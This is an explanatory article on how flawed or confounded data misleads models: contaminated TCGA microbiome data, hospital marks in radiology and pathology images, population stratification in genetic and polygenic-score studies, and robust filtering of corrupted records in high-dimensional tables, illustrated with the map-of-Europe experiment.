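More than a dozen other studies had already reused the data. One predicted breast cancer survival from 15 microbes, including an archaeon that lives in hot vents on the sea floor. Another predicted patients' survival and response to drugs. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted it because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method (*Retraction Note*, 2025). Independent teams can appear to confirm a finding when they all use the same faulty data.

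### Which microbes remain

Some tumours do contain microbes, despite the retraction. Ge and colleagues found more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus (HPV), a known cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* compared bacterial counts from TCGA's mouth tumours with counts from an earlier study that used a different sequencing technique. The retracted method's counts had effectively no correlation with the earlier ones (−0.03). Another way of processing TCGA's data gave a correlation of 0.73, so the sequences did contain usable information about bacteria.

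Gihawi and colleagues (2025) tested whether each cancer has its own microbes, using tumours from 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer. The data came from Genomics England and had weaker batch effects than TCGA. The median AUC was 0.85, but only 18% of the samples that a typical classifier assigned to its target cancer were actually that type.

The two figures are compatible because each cancer is rare among the 22. If a cancer makes up 1/22 of the samples, and a classifier detects 67% of its cases and correctly rejects 85% of the others (the medians in this study), the share of positive results that are correct is

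(0.045 × 0.67) / (0.045 × 0.67 + 0.955 × 0.15),

or about 18%. For colorectal cancer, the share was 95%. It was 45% for oral cancer and 39% for cancers of the upper digestive tract, but only the colorectal classifier did significantly better than one that always answered "no".

The colorectal result also appeared in other data. In Ge and colleagues' cleaned version of TCGA, 85 genera were unusually common or rare in colorectal tumours, and 69 of them also stood out in the Genomics England data. A laboratory's own contaminants would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in both. But the bowel is full of bacteria with or without a tumour, so these microbes may show which organ the tissue came from and have nothing to do with the cancer.

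Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability*, reached a more favourable conclusion about TCGA. They compared the updated microbial profiles from the two sides of the dispute. For 19 or 20 of 24 cancers, depending on which side's profile they started from, the profile was closer to the other side's profile of the same cancer than to profiles of other cancers. They took this as evidence that the signatures are biological and not a product of the processing.

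The comparison does make a processing error less likely, but 1,808 of the 2,327 tumours were in both profiles, so if a hospital's bacteria got into a tube with the tumour, they would appear in both. Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues had earlier found that contaminants in TCGA have a distinct signature for each sequencing centre. The two profiles also performed unevenly on microbes known to be linked to cancer. Both detected HPV well but did poorly on hepatitis B virus and the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. One detected Epstein–Barr virus in stomach tumours, while the other missed it entirely.

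Laboratories can identify many contaminants by processing blanks, tubes that contain no sample, alongside the real samples. Any DNA in a blank must have come from the laboratory. According to *The new microbiome on the block*, a review of the field, a study by Nejman and colleagues used more than 800 blanks, but TCGA had none. Researchers can't add them now. Another review, *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, concludes that bacteria probably do live in tumours, though far fewer than early estimates suggested. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* considers the dispute unresolved for tissues and blood that contain very little microbial DNA.

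### Hospital marks in medical images

The same problem had appeared in radiology before the cancer study. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify an image's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side.

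Ranking the images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86. The network trained on both systems reached 0.93 on new images from them, but only 0.82 on images from a third system. The 0.93 is much less impressive given that the network could have reached 0.86 just by identifying the hospital system.

In a more extreme case, many developers of COVID-19 detection models took X-rays of infected patients from one public collection and X-rays of uninfected people from another, so the source almost determined the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports that networks trained on such data did very well on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from other hospitals. The networks' decisions depended partly on text and markers near the edges of the images.

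In pathology, the mark can cover the whole image. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue before scanning them, and the colours vary with the chemicals and the scanner. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy and bias*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) showed that networks could identify which site had submitted a TCGA slide, even after standard colour corrections. Survival, genetic mutations and tumour stage differed between sites, so models that seemed to predict these from the tissue could get inflated scores by recognising the site. The site was also correlated with patients' ethnicity.

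Developers have since trained much larger pathology models, often on slides from many hospitals. These foundation models turn an image into a list of numbers, which other researchers can use to build classifiers. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found strong hospital marks in all ten models they tested, even though varied training data might be expected to make these marks less important.

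One study of ten models examined each image's neighbours, meaning the images that a model represented with similar numbers. It divided the number of neighbours that showed the same kind of tissue but came from another hospital by the number that came from the same hospital but showed another kind of tissue. If an image has 15 neighbours of the first sort and 20 of the second, the ratio is 0.75, and the hospital matters more than the biology. Only one of the ten models had an overall ratio above 1, and it was only slightly above. When classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse an image with images of other cancers from the same hospital.

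*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to 20 models and 34 medical centres. Every model was affected, though some much less than others. Choosing a less affected model and correcting its output reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them.

### Testing on sources left out of training

The most direct remedy for a misleading test set is to test on sources the model was not trained on. With ten hospitals, a developer can train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each hospital has served as the test set once. In the example with the printed letter, testing on the third hospital would show that the letter rule is useless there.

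For collections with many sites, Howard and colleagues proposed keeping all the slides from each site together, in either the training data or the test data, and choosing the groups of sites so that each has a similar mix of outcomes. This isn't possible if every site has only one outcome. If one hospital supplies all the patients and another supplies all the healthy people, leaving out either hospital removes a whole class from training.

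The number of sources limits how much such a test can show, just as the number of clinics limited the accuracy of the average blood pressure. Accuracy can also fall because the new hospital has sicker patients, harder cases or different standards for diagnosis, so even a model that judged only the lungs could do worse there.

A good result on a new source is also ambiguous, because the new source may carry the same mark as the old ones. Suppose that every hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients, and that 90% of portable X-rays show pneumonia but only 10% of the others do. A model that predicts pneumonia whenever it recognises the portable scanner will be right 90% of the time at every hospital, including those left out of training. It would fail only if a hospital began to use its scanners differently. DeGrave and colleagues warned of the same problem in the COVID-19 models,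 where some shortcuts may not reduce accuracy at a new hospital.

Shared processing can have a similar effect. If a developer normalises all the data together before leaving a source out for testing, the test records may end up with the same artificial values as the training records. The developer has to leave that source out of the normalisation too.

A developer can also check for a shared mark without a new source by removing the evidence the model is supposed to use, then training and testing it again. For chest X-rays, this would mean covering the lungs. Gihawi and colleagues did the equivalent in 2023 when they kept only microbes with no reads, which should have reduced accuracy to chance. If accuracy stays high, something other than the intended evidence predicts the label, though the check can't show how much the original model relied on that other signal.

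## How does mixing human populations mislead a genetic model?

Because of population structure, a person's genetic variants show roughly where their ancestors lived, so a developer can't remove ancestry from a genetic record the way they can crop a printed letter out of an X-ray. If populations also differ in how often people get a disease, for whatever reason, a model can link the disease to variants that have no effect on it, even when every record is correct.

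### Two groups and a harmless variant

Suppose a study pools 1,000 people from each of two groups. An allele has a frequency of 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. A disease affects 20% of the first group and 5% of the second because their diets differ. The allele has no effect on the disease in either group.

| | First group | Second group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 50 | 250 |
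| Allele's frequency among them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 950 | 1,750 |
| Allele's frequency among them | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.47 |

Four fifths of the patients come from the first group, so the allele's frequency among patients is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Fewer than half of the healthy people come from that group, so the allele's frequency among healthy people is 0.47. The allele therefore appears, from the pooled figures alone, to more than double the odds of disease.

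As with other systematic errors, a larger study would only make the false result look more certain. The gap of 0.21 is about 2.3 standard errors with 200 people, 7.4 with 2,000 and 23 with 20,000. Genome-wide studies usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, or about 5.5 standard errors, so the association would meet the threshold in a study of 2,000 people but not in one of 200.

*Why structure matters* (Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg, 2019) repeats a classic example about skill with chopsticks. Because this skill depends mainly on culture, a worldwide genetic study of it would mostly find variants that happen to be more common in East Asia.

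### Comparing people with similar ancestry

One way to correct for this is matching, which means choosing healthy people with the same mix of backgrounds as the patients. In the example, 200 healthy people from the first group and 50 from the second would have an allele frequency of 0.68, the same as the patients. But this discards 1,500 of the 1,750 healthy people, and it works only if someone has recorded which group each person belongs to. Matching can also miss differences within a group. If the first group includes highland and lowland villages with different diets and allele frequencies, a smaller version of the same problem remains.

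Adjusting for principal components avoids the need for recorded groups. The researcher runs PCA on a large set of common variants, which gives each person a position on several axes of ancestry. (For Europeans, the first two axes roughly reproduce a map of Europe.) The researcher then fits a regression for each variant:

trait = a + β × copies of the allele + c₁PC₁ + … + c₁₀PC₁₀ + error.

Here β estimates how the trait differs between people with the same position but different numbers of copies. In the example, the first axis would separate the two groups, and β would fall to about zero.

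This adjustment often leaves some confounding (Young, 2024, *Genome-wide association studies have problems due to confounding*). To find out why, Zaidi and Mathieson (2020), in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores*, simulated 9,000 people living in 36 regions on a square grid. The simulated trait depended only on the environment, so any association with a variant had to be false. The regions had always been partly separate in one version and had separated only 100 generations ago in the other, which is closer to the history of Britain.

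Common variants are mostly older than 100 generations, so their frequencies had hardly diverged between the recently separated regions. The first 100 components of common variants explained only 3% of the variation along the main axis of rare variants, compared with 50% when the separation was old. With recent separation, a gradual change in the environment across the grid produced false associations. Components calculated from rare variants removed them, but the 100 components of common variants did not. When the environmental effect was confined to one region, neither kind of component fully corrected the false associations, which mostly involved rare variants.

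Mixed models use the genetic similarity between every pair of people instead of a few axes. The model is

y = xβ + g + e,

where y is the trait, x is the number of copies of the allele and e is random error. The term g varies from person to person, and its covariance between two people is proportional to their genetic similarity. The model therefore allows for similar people having similar traits before it attributes anything to the variant. This handles close relatives as well as distant ancestry. However, researchers usually calculate similarity from common variants, so mixed models performed much like principal components in Zaidi and Mathieson's simulations.

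Comparisons within families rely on random inheritance. A parent who has two different alleles passes on one of them by chance, so siblings can differ at a variant even though they have the same ancestry. The researcher regresses the difference between the siblings' traits on the difference in how many copies of the allele they carry. In the two-group example, this gives a β of about zero, because siblings belong to the same group.

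Comparing siblings can still leave some bias. Veller and Coop (2024), in *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, show that the estimated effect of one variant can include the effect of another far away on the same chromosome, because siblings often inherit the two together. They expect this bias to be small for most human variants. One sibling's genes may also affect the other's trait, for instance through behaviour at home.

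Few studies have genetic data on whole families, which limits sample size. Some researchers therefore select variants in a large ordinary study and then re-estimate their effects in siblings. Zaidi and Mathieson found that this reduces the bias but does not eliminate it. The new effect estimates are sound, but the first step is more likely to pick variants whose frequencies vary with the environment.

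### How small biases add up

Many traits depend on thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. A polygenic score combines these effects to predict a trait from a person's DNA. Blanc and Berg (2020), in *How well can we separate genetics from the environment?*, explain that geneticists take the effect of each variant from a genome-wide association study and calculate each person's score as

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ,

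where x is the person's number of copies of each allele and β is its estimated effect. The score is a linear model with one weight for each variant. It often includes variants that do not pass the significance threshold on their own, because together they can improve the prediction.

Suppose a height score uses 1,700 variants, and each allele is 5 percentage points more or less common in the north of a continent. Northerners are taller because of their diet, and an imperfect correction leaves a bias of 0.2 mm in each estimated effect. The bias is positive for alleles that are more common in the north and negative for the others.

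People have two copies of each variant, so each variant adds 2 × 0.05 × 0.2 mm, or 0.02 mm, to the predicted difference between north and south. Alleles that are rarer in the north add the same amount, because their frequency difference and bias are both negative. The total is 34 mm. If the biases had random signs, most would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.8 mm. A bias too small to notice in any single variant can therefore create a predicted difference of more than 3 cm between populations.

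### Selection for height in Europe

This kind of accumulation misled several studies of European height. From 2012 on, researchers reported that northern Europeans had higher height scores than southern Europeans. The gradient seemed too steep to result from genetic drift (random change in allele frequencies over generations), so they concluded that natural selection had favoured tallness in the north. Barton and colleagues cite one analysis with a p-value of 10⁻⁷⁴.

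Most of these studies took their effect estimates from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies with a total of 253,288 people of European ancestry. Each of the 79 had adjusted for principal components separately, and some were small, which makes ancestry harder to detect and correct for.

Two 2019 papers repeated the analyses with UK Biobank, which has genetic and health data on about 500,000 people in Britain. Berg, Harpak and colleagues published *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*. Sohail, Maier and colleagues, who included some of the researchers behind the earlier claims, published *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*. Both papers used estimates from about 337,000 unrelated people of British ancestry, and in both the evidence for selection shrank sharply or disappeared.

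Sohail and colleagues used a statistic called Qₓ to measure how much average scores varied among 19 European populations. Genetic drift alone should give a value of about 18.

| Source of effect estimates | Qₓ with variants at p < 0.01 | Qₓ with variants at p < 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| GIANT | 1,100 | 48 |
| UK Biobank | 64 | 33 |

Most of GIANT's signal came from weakly associated variants, whose true effects are so small that a slight bias matters. When Sohail and colleagues used effects estimated in UK Biobank siblings, the excess variation disappeared.

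The individual GIANT estimates were good. Across 1,652 variants, Berg and colleagues found a squared correlation of 0.78 between the GIANT and UK Biobank effects. But where the two disagreed, alleles more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have larger positive effects in GIANT. This geographic pattern accounted for only 6% of the variation in the disagreements, but it was in the same direction as the supposed selection.

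Berg and colleagues repeated the UK Biobank analysis on the British sample without correcting for ancestry, because the correction could have removed part of the effect of tall alleles if they really were more common in the north. The north–south gradient still did not appear. The sample's more uniform ancestry evidently mattered more than the method of correction. When Sohail and colleagues included UK Biobank participants of all ancestries and made no correction, the effect estimates showed the same geographic bias as GIANT's.

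Estimates from about 17,500 sibling pairs had also seemed to support the earlier claims. They showed the same gradient, although family data should have been free of this kind of confounding. The researchers who released those estimates later found that a software bug had left ancestry effects in them. One warning sign was that the evolutionarily older allele seemed to increase height at 1,201 of 1,642 variants. In the corrected data, it did so at 851 of 1,699, almost exactly half, and the evidence for selection disappeared.

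Selection may still have had some effect on height. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* compared height associations with a measure of recent changes in allele frequency. The correlation was 0.022 with ordinary estimates and fell to 0.012 with sibling estimates, but stayed above zero. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians*, a study of ancient DNA, links the height difference between northern and southern Europe to migration instead. It found that height scores followed the amount of ancestry from Bronze Age Steppe herders.

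### Accuracy and genetic distance

A polygenic score can also fail when researchers apply it to people unlike those in its training data. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British people and applied them to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank. They measured each person's genetic distance from the centre of the training group along 20 principal components.

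Estimated accuracy fell steadily with distance, with an average correlation of −0.95 across the traits. Among people of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the nearest tenth. Accuracy was about the same for the nearest tenth of Hispanic Latino people as for the most distant tenth of the European-ancestry group, so a single figure for each ethnic group would have hidden much of the variation.

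These accuracies came from a formula that assumes each variant has the same effect in everyone, and Ding and colleagues describe them as upper limits. They also compared the height scores with people's measured heights in 20 bands of genetic distance. Accuracy still fell as distance increased, with a correlation of −0.92.

In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained scores for 15 traits on 336,923 people in UK Biobank and tested them on 69,500 others. When they divided the test group into bands of 278 people by genetic distance from the training group, the accuracy of the height score fell almost steadily with distance. But distance explained only 0.51% of the variation in individuals' squared prediction errors.

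The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Errors differ a great deal even between people at the same distance, because of environment and chance. Suppose errors follow a bell curve and the expected squared error varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10% of its average. Knowing every person's expected squared error exactly would then explain only about 0.5% of the variation in the actual squared errors. Distance can therefore predict average accuracy well but still be a poor guide to how wrong one person's score will be.

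Neighbourhood deprivation was about as strongly related to prediction error as genetic distance was. An index of deprivation explained between 0.02% and 0.53% of the variation in squared errors, and for most traits it explained more than genetic distance did. Predictions were worse for people in more deprived areas for 11 of the 15 traits.

The pattern also depended on the trait. Weight scores were most accurate at intermediate distances, while scores for white blood cell counts lost nearly all their accuracy a short distance from the training group. Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that disease has changed the genetics of the immune system unusually fast. When they re-estimated the effects of variants in people fairly close to the training group, 31.7% of the effects in the score for lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, changed sign, compared with 9.6% for triglycerides, a type of blood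 fat.

Scores trained on other populations can lose accuracy with distance too. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* tested scores for whether people had ever started smoking, using training samples from several ancestries. Every score became less accurate farther from its training sample, though the correlation between accuracy and distance ranged from −0.96 for the European score to −0.33 for the African one.

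### Why scores lose accuracy

Confounding is one cause of error. If a height score partly reflects the effects of diet in northern Europe, it will make errors wherever ancestry and diet are correlated differently. Comparing people within families can correct the score's weights, but adding more data from the same mixture of people will not.

Scores can also lose accuracy without any confounding, because the correlations between variants differ between populations. A genome-wide study often detects a marker, a variant that doesn't affect the trait itself but that people tend to inherit together with one that does. If the marker and the causal variant have a correlation of 0.9 in the training population, the marker accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the causal variant's variation. In a population where the correlation is 0.3, it accounts for only 9%.

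Allele frequency also matters, because a variant with frequency p and effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance of a trait. If its frequency is 0.5 in one population and 0.05 in another, its contribution falls from 0.5β² to 0.095β², even though its effect on each carrier is the same. In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) studied the accuracy lost when researchers apply European scores to people of African ancestry. They estimated that differences in allele frequency and in the correlations between markers and causal variants explain 70% to 80% of this loss for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. Using the causal variants instead of markers would avoid the changing correlations, but researchers rarely know which variants are causal.

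A third cause is that the training data includes too few people from a population. According to *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits*, about 86% of participants in genome-wide studies are of European descent. *Analysis of polygenic risk score usage and performance in diverse human populations* found that 67% of polygenic score studies from 2008 to 2017 included only people of European ancestry, and that 3.8% studied African, Hispanic or Indigenous groups.

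A variant that is absent from the training data gets no weight in the model. The Duffy-null variant is strongly associated with the number of neutrophils, another type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry. It is so rare in Europeans that Ding and colleagues' training data excluded it. In Los Angeles, people genetically farther from the training group had slightly fewer neutrophils on average, but their scores predicted slightly more. A sample from a population where the variant is common could reveal its effect, but adding a million British participants would hardly help.

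Pooling every available population does not always produce the best genetic score. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* tested seven scores on 3,180 people of African ancestry. The score trained on Southern African data, from the population genetically closest to the test group, explained 0.11% of the variation in kidney function, while the score that combined all ancestries explained 0.007%. Neither would be useful in a clinic, and with seven scores tested, the best result (p = 0.037) could easily be due to chance.

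### Should a model ignore ancestry?

Whether ancestry is a nuisance depends partly on what the model is for. In the example with two groups, the harmless allele helps predict disease in the pooled population. Someone with two copies probably belongs to the first group and has a 19% risk, while someone with none has a 6% risk. But the allele does not help predict disease within either group, and changing it would not change anyone's risk. Asking people which group they belong to would predict the disease better.

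Barton and colleagues accept that a confounded score may sometimes be good enough for medicine. If a score is used only to recommend more frequent check-ups, it may not matter why it works. They are much more cautious about scores for intelligence and educational attainment, where they think the benefits are far from obvious and the risk of misuse is clear.

Removing everything that varies with ancestry can also discard real causes. A model that excluded Duffy-null because it is mostly found in people of African ancestry would lose one of the best genetic predictors of their neutrophil counts. But a difference in average scores is poor evidence of a genetic difference between populations. In UK Biobank, Ding and colleagues found 30 traits for which the score and the trait changed in opposite directions as genetic distance increased.

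Family data can help separate the two possibilities. *Within-family effect of ancestry on complex traits in a Mexican population* (Wang, Berumen and colleagues, 2026) uses data from people in Mexico City, most of whom have both Indigenous American and European ancestors. Siblings inherit slightly different proportions of each ancestry by chance. The paper tests whether these differences are associated with 15 traits in 17,627 families, and compares the results with those for 52,583 unrelated people.

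Among unrelated people, the estimated height difference between entirely Indigenous American and entirely European ancestry was −1.98 standard deviations, or about 13 cm. Within families it was −1.51, so most of the association remained. An extra 10 percentage points of Indigenous American ancestry multiplied the odds of type 2 diabetes by 1.19 among unrelated people and by 1.67 within families (plausible range 1.28 to 2.18). Education was as strongly associated with ancestry as height was among unrelated people (−2.03), but the association was close to zero within families, which points to social or environmental causes. A model that adjusted for all differences in ancestry would therefore lose real information about height, while one that treated them all as genetic would be wrong about education.

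These estimates require a large extrapolation. Within families, the proportion of Indigenous American ancestry had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, which corresponds to about 2 mm of height. The comparison also can't show how ancestry affects a trait. Wang, Berumen and colleagues point out that siblings may differ in skin tone, and that people may treat the darker one worse. This discrimination could produce a difference between siblings that looks biological. A model that only has to predict the trait could use that difference, but a researcher looking for the biological causes of a disease would need to exclude it.

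## Can corrupted records be found without knowing which sources to trust?

Comparing siblings works because the researcher knows who is related to whom. A developer who merges records from many suppliers may have no such information and can only look for signs of corruption in the records themselves. A blood pressure of 900 is easy to spot. But in a table with thousands of columns, a small share of the records can do serious damage even though each looks ordinary.

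### An ordinary distance from the centre

A table might have 10 million records and 10,000 independent features, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A record's distance from the centre is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The squared values average 1, so the sum is about 10,000 and the distance about 100. Chance differences among so many features largely cancel, so nearly every record is between 98 and 102 from the centre, and none is close to it.

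An attacker replaces 1% of the records with rows that contain a 1 in every column. A 1 is an ordinary value for each of these features, and each planted row's distance from the centre is √10,000, which is exactly 100. But the planted rows all lie in the same direction, so they move the table's average by 1% of 100, which is 1. In clean data, the average of 10 million records is typically off by only 0.03.

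Identical rows would reveal the attack, but an attacker can avoid this by varying them slightly. If the planted values have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.44, the rows all differ, lie about 100 from the centre and still do 90% of the damage.

Diakonikolas and Kane use a case like this to explain why checks on single records fail. A distance limit that excluded the planted rows would also exclude about half of the good ones. They add that a developer doesn't need to find every corrupted record. If the 100,000 planted rows lay 100 from the centre in random directions, they might be impossible to tell from good records, but their effects would mostly cancel, moving the average by only about 0.003. Serious harm requires many records that err in the same direction, which creates a detectable pattern in the data.

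The trace is in the variance. A good record's distance of 100 is the combined result of small deviations in 10,000 directions, and along any one of them it typically deviates by about 1. The planted rows deviate by 100 along a single direction. If a share ε of the records lies a distance D from the rest along some direction, with no spread of its own, the variance along that direction is

(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)D².

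With 1% of the records planted at a distance of 100, the variance is about 100 instead of 1. In a clean table of this size, random variation would not raise the variance in any direction much above 1.06.

| Distance of planted rows along the shared direction | Shift in the average | Variance along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.03 |

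If an attacker halves the distance, the damage halves but the added variance falls by three quarters. Small shifts can therefore escape notice, even though large ones are easy to detect.

### Why older methods fall short

Most familiar robust estimators ignore this trace. In the example, they do no better than the plain average.

| Estimate of the centre | Distance from the true centre |
|---|---|
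| Average of all records | 1.0 |
| Average without records more than 103 from the centre | 1.0 |
| Median of each column | 1.3 |
| Geometric median | 1.0 |
| Average of the good records alone | 0.03 |

The planted rows move the median of each column by only 0.013, but the shifts all have the same sign, and over 10,000 columns they combine to √10,000 × 0.013, or 1.3. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the records. It limits the influence of distant records, but the planted rows are no farther away than the good ones.

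Another common method is to fit a model to small random samples in the hope that one contains no corrupted records. A model with 10,000 features needs at least 10,000 records. If 1% of records are corrupted, the chance that a sample of that size contains none of them is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

The statistician John Tukey proposed a better median that uses every direction in the data, not just the columns. It is accurate, but there are infinitely many directions, and Diakonikolas and Kane report that computing it is intractable in general. In 1997, Huber, who had proposed the older model of corruption, complained that recent robust methods seemed unable to handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

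### Filtering along one direction at a time

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, improved a method called filtering, which they had introduced two years earlier. It avoids checking every direction by checking only the one with the most variance:

1. Compute the average of the records and their covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of features varies together.
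2. Find the direction in which the records vary most. This is the first axis that PCA would produce.
3. If the variance along it is no higher than clean data should have, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each record lies from the average along that direction, remove the most extreme records and start again.

Stopping is safe because corrupted records can't move the average far without raising the variance in some direction. To shift the average by δ, a share ε of the records must lie δ/ε from the true average, on average, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance. If no direction has a high variance, the computed average must be close to the true one, even if many corrupted records remain.

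It is difficult to choose the cutoff beyond which records are removed. One version sets it by multiplying the largest deviation by a random number between 0 and 1 that is more likely to be near 1. This makes a record's chance of removal proportional to its squared deviation. Variance is the average of the squared deviations, so if corrupted records account for most of the variance, they also account for most of the expected removals. The proof shows that each round removes, on average, at least two corrupted records for every good one.

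In the example, the planted rows lie 99 from the contaminated average along their shared direction, and nearly every good record lies within 7. The cutoff would fall below 7 in fewer than 1% of runs. In the rest, one round would remove every planted row and no good records.

Good and corrupted records usually overlap, so the filter has to remove some good ones too. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, an earlier method that removed only outliers had errors that grew with the number of features.

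### What the guarantee requires

The main guarantee assumes that the good records have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Given on the order of (d/ε) log d records, where d is the number of features, the filter then returns an average whose error is at most a constant times

√ε σ.

In the example, the formula gives about 9 million records, up to an unspecified constant, and √ε σ is 0.1. The number of features affects how many records the filter needs but not the error bound. The plain average's possible error does grow with the number of features, because an attacker whose records stay at an ordinary distance can move the average by ε√d, which is 1 with 10,000 features and 10 with a million.

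No method can improve on √ε σ by more than a constant factor under this assumption. In good data with a variance of σ², 1% of the records could genuinely lie about 10σ from the rest, which would move the true average by about 0.1σ. An attacker could also plant 1% of the records in the same place. The two tables would look identical, so any procedure must be wrong about at least one of them.

If the good records also have tails as thin as a bell curve's and the same known variance in every direction, the error bound falls to the order of ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.02 in the example. Reaching this bound takes more data, on the order of d/ε² records, or 100 million in the example.

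Some assumption about the clean data is unavoidable. Diakonikolas and Kane describe data in which the mean appears in a share ε of the records and no other value repeats. With clean data, anyone could find the mean by looking for the repeated value. An adversary who controls a share ε of the records can delete every copy of it, leaving no way to find the mean from the data.

The theory also gives cautious cutoffs. When the researchers first implemented the filter with these cutoffs, it removed no outliers in many realistic tests. They therefore adjusted the cutoff until the filter removed between 0.5 and 1.5 times ε, the assumed share of corrupted data. This makes the method practical, but the user has to guess ε.

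With this adjustment, the filter performed well on artificial data. In one test, 10% of the records were corrupted and the number of features ranged from 100 to 400. Half of the corrupted records lay closer to the centre than the good ones, at a distance of about 14 compared with 20 when there were 400 features. The filter's error was almost the same as that of averaging only the good records, while the errors of the plain average, the geometric median and distance limits grew with the number of features.

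### The map of Europe

The best-known test of the filter used human genetic data. Novembre and colleagues (2008) had run PCA on data from 1,387 Europeans and plotted each person on the first two axes. When they coloured the points by country of origin, the plot resembled a map of Europe.

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested whether this pattern would survive corruption. They started with a published version of the data that PCA had reduced to 20 columns, and rotated it at random so that the main patterns no longer lined up with particular columns. They then added artificial records. Agrawal, Ali and Boyd, who repeated the experiment in *Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (2021), give their number as 154, or 10% of the enlarged table. The added records had no negative values, so they all lay towards one side of the data.

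Diakonikolas and colleagues report that PCA no longer produced a recognisable map, and that removing the records farthest from the centre didn't help. They then used a more elaborate version of the filter to estimate the covariance matrix, from which PCA gets its axes. The basic filter protects an average by looking for unusual variance in the features, while this version protects the variances themselves by looking for unusual variance in the products of pairs of features. Twenty columns produce 210 such products, counting squares, and 10,000 columns would produce about 50 million.

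Filtering the data recovered most of the map. Only one of the other robust methods the researchers tried produced a meaningful picture, and it was more skewed. They preferred their own result but acknowledged that there was no correct answer to compare it with.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the damage more mildly. In their plot of the corrupted data, the added records sat on the right and the resemblance to Europe was "substantially reduced" but still partly visible. The two papers describe the added values slightly differently, so their plots may not show quite the same data. Agrawal and colleagues also note that the filter recovered the map only after its designers had tuned several settings.

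They recovered the map without removing anyone. They linked each person to the 15 most similar people, then looked for an arrangement on the page that kept linked people close and others apart. Beyond a certain length, the penalty for long links grew in proportion to the length rather than its square, so a few bad links could not distort the whole map. The result looked almost identical to the map from clean data. This method is useful for drawing a plot, but it doesn't produce a cleaned dataset for training a model.

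The experiment was easier in one respect than finding real errors, because the 20 columns had already been computed from clean data. In practice, bad records would be present from the start and could influence which 20 columns PCA kept. The original map also depended on selection. Novembre and colleagues began with about 3,000 people and kept those most likely to have European ancestry. Agrawal and colleagues say the map does not appear without this cleaning.

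### When a small group looks like corruption

The filter also removed some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the data came from Turkey. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider the removals reasonable, since these people could count as outliers in a mostly Western European dataset.

Whether that is an error depends on what the data are for. By the definition in the opening section, a Turkish record is corrupted if the model is meant to describe Western Europe, but not if it is meant to describe all the countries in the study. The filter uses only the positions of the records and a guess at how many are bad, so it cannot distinguish a small group with unusual ancestry from a small batch of faulty samples.

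The limit of √ε σ has the same cause. If a genuine group makes up 1% of a table and lies 10 standard deviations from the rest, it raises the variance in that direction from 1 to 2, just as planted records would. Better cutoffs can't distinguish the two cases, because the table lacks the information needed.

An overall measure of accuracy would not reveal the loss either. Four people are 0.3% of 1,387, so a model could fail for everyone like them and its average score would hardly change. The error bound also applies to the whole population, not to any group within it. For a polygenic score, the filter could remove an underrepresented population entirely, including the few carriers of a variant such as Duffy-null, and the variant would then get no weight.

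A group's size gives it some protection. The filter was set to expect about 150 corrupted records, so it could not have discarded a Turkish group of several hundred. A researcher can also inspect the removed records before deleting them. In a table this small, listing their countries would have shown the pattern at once.

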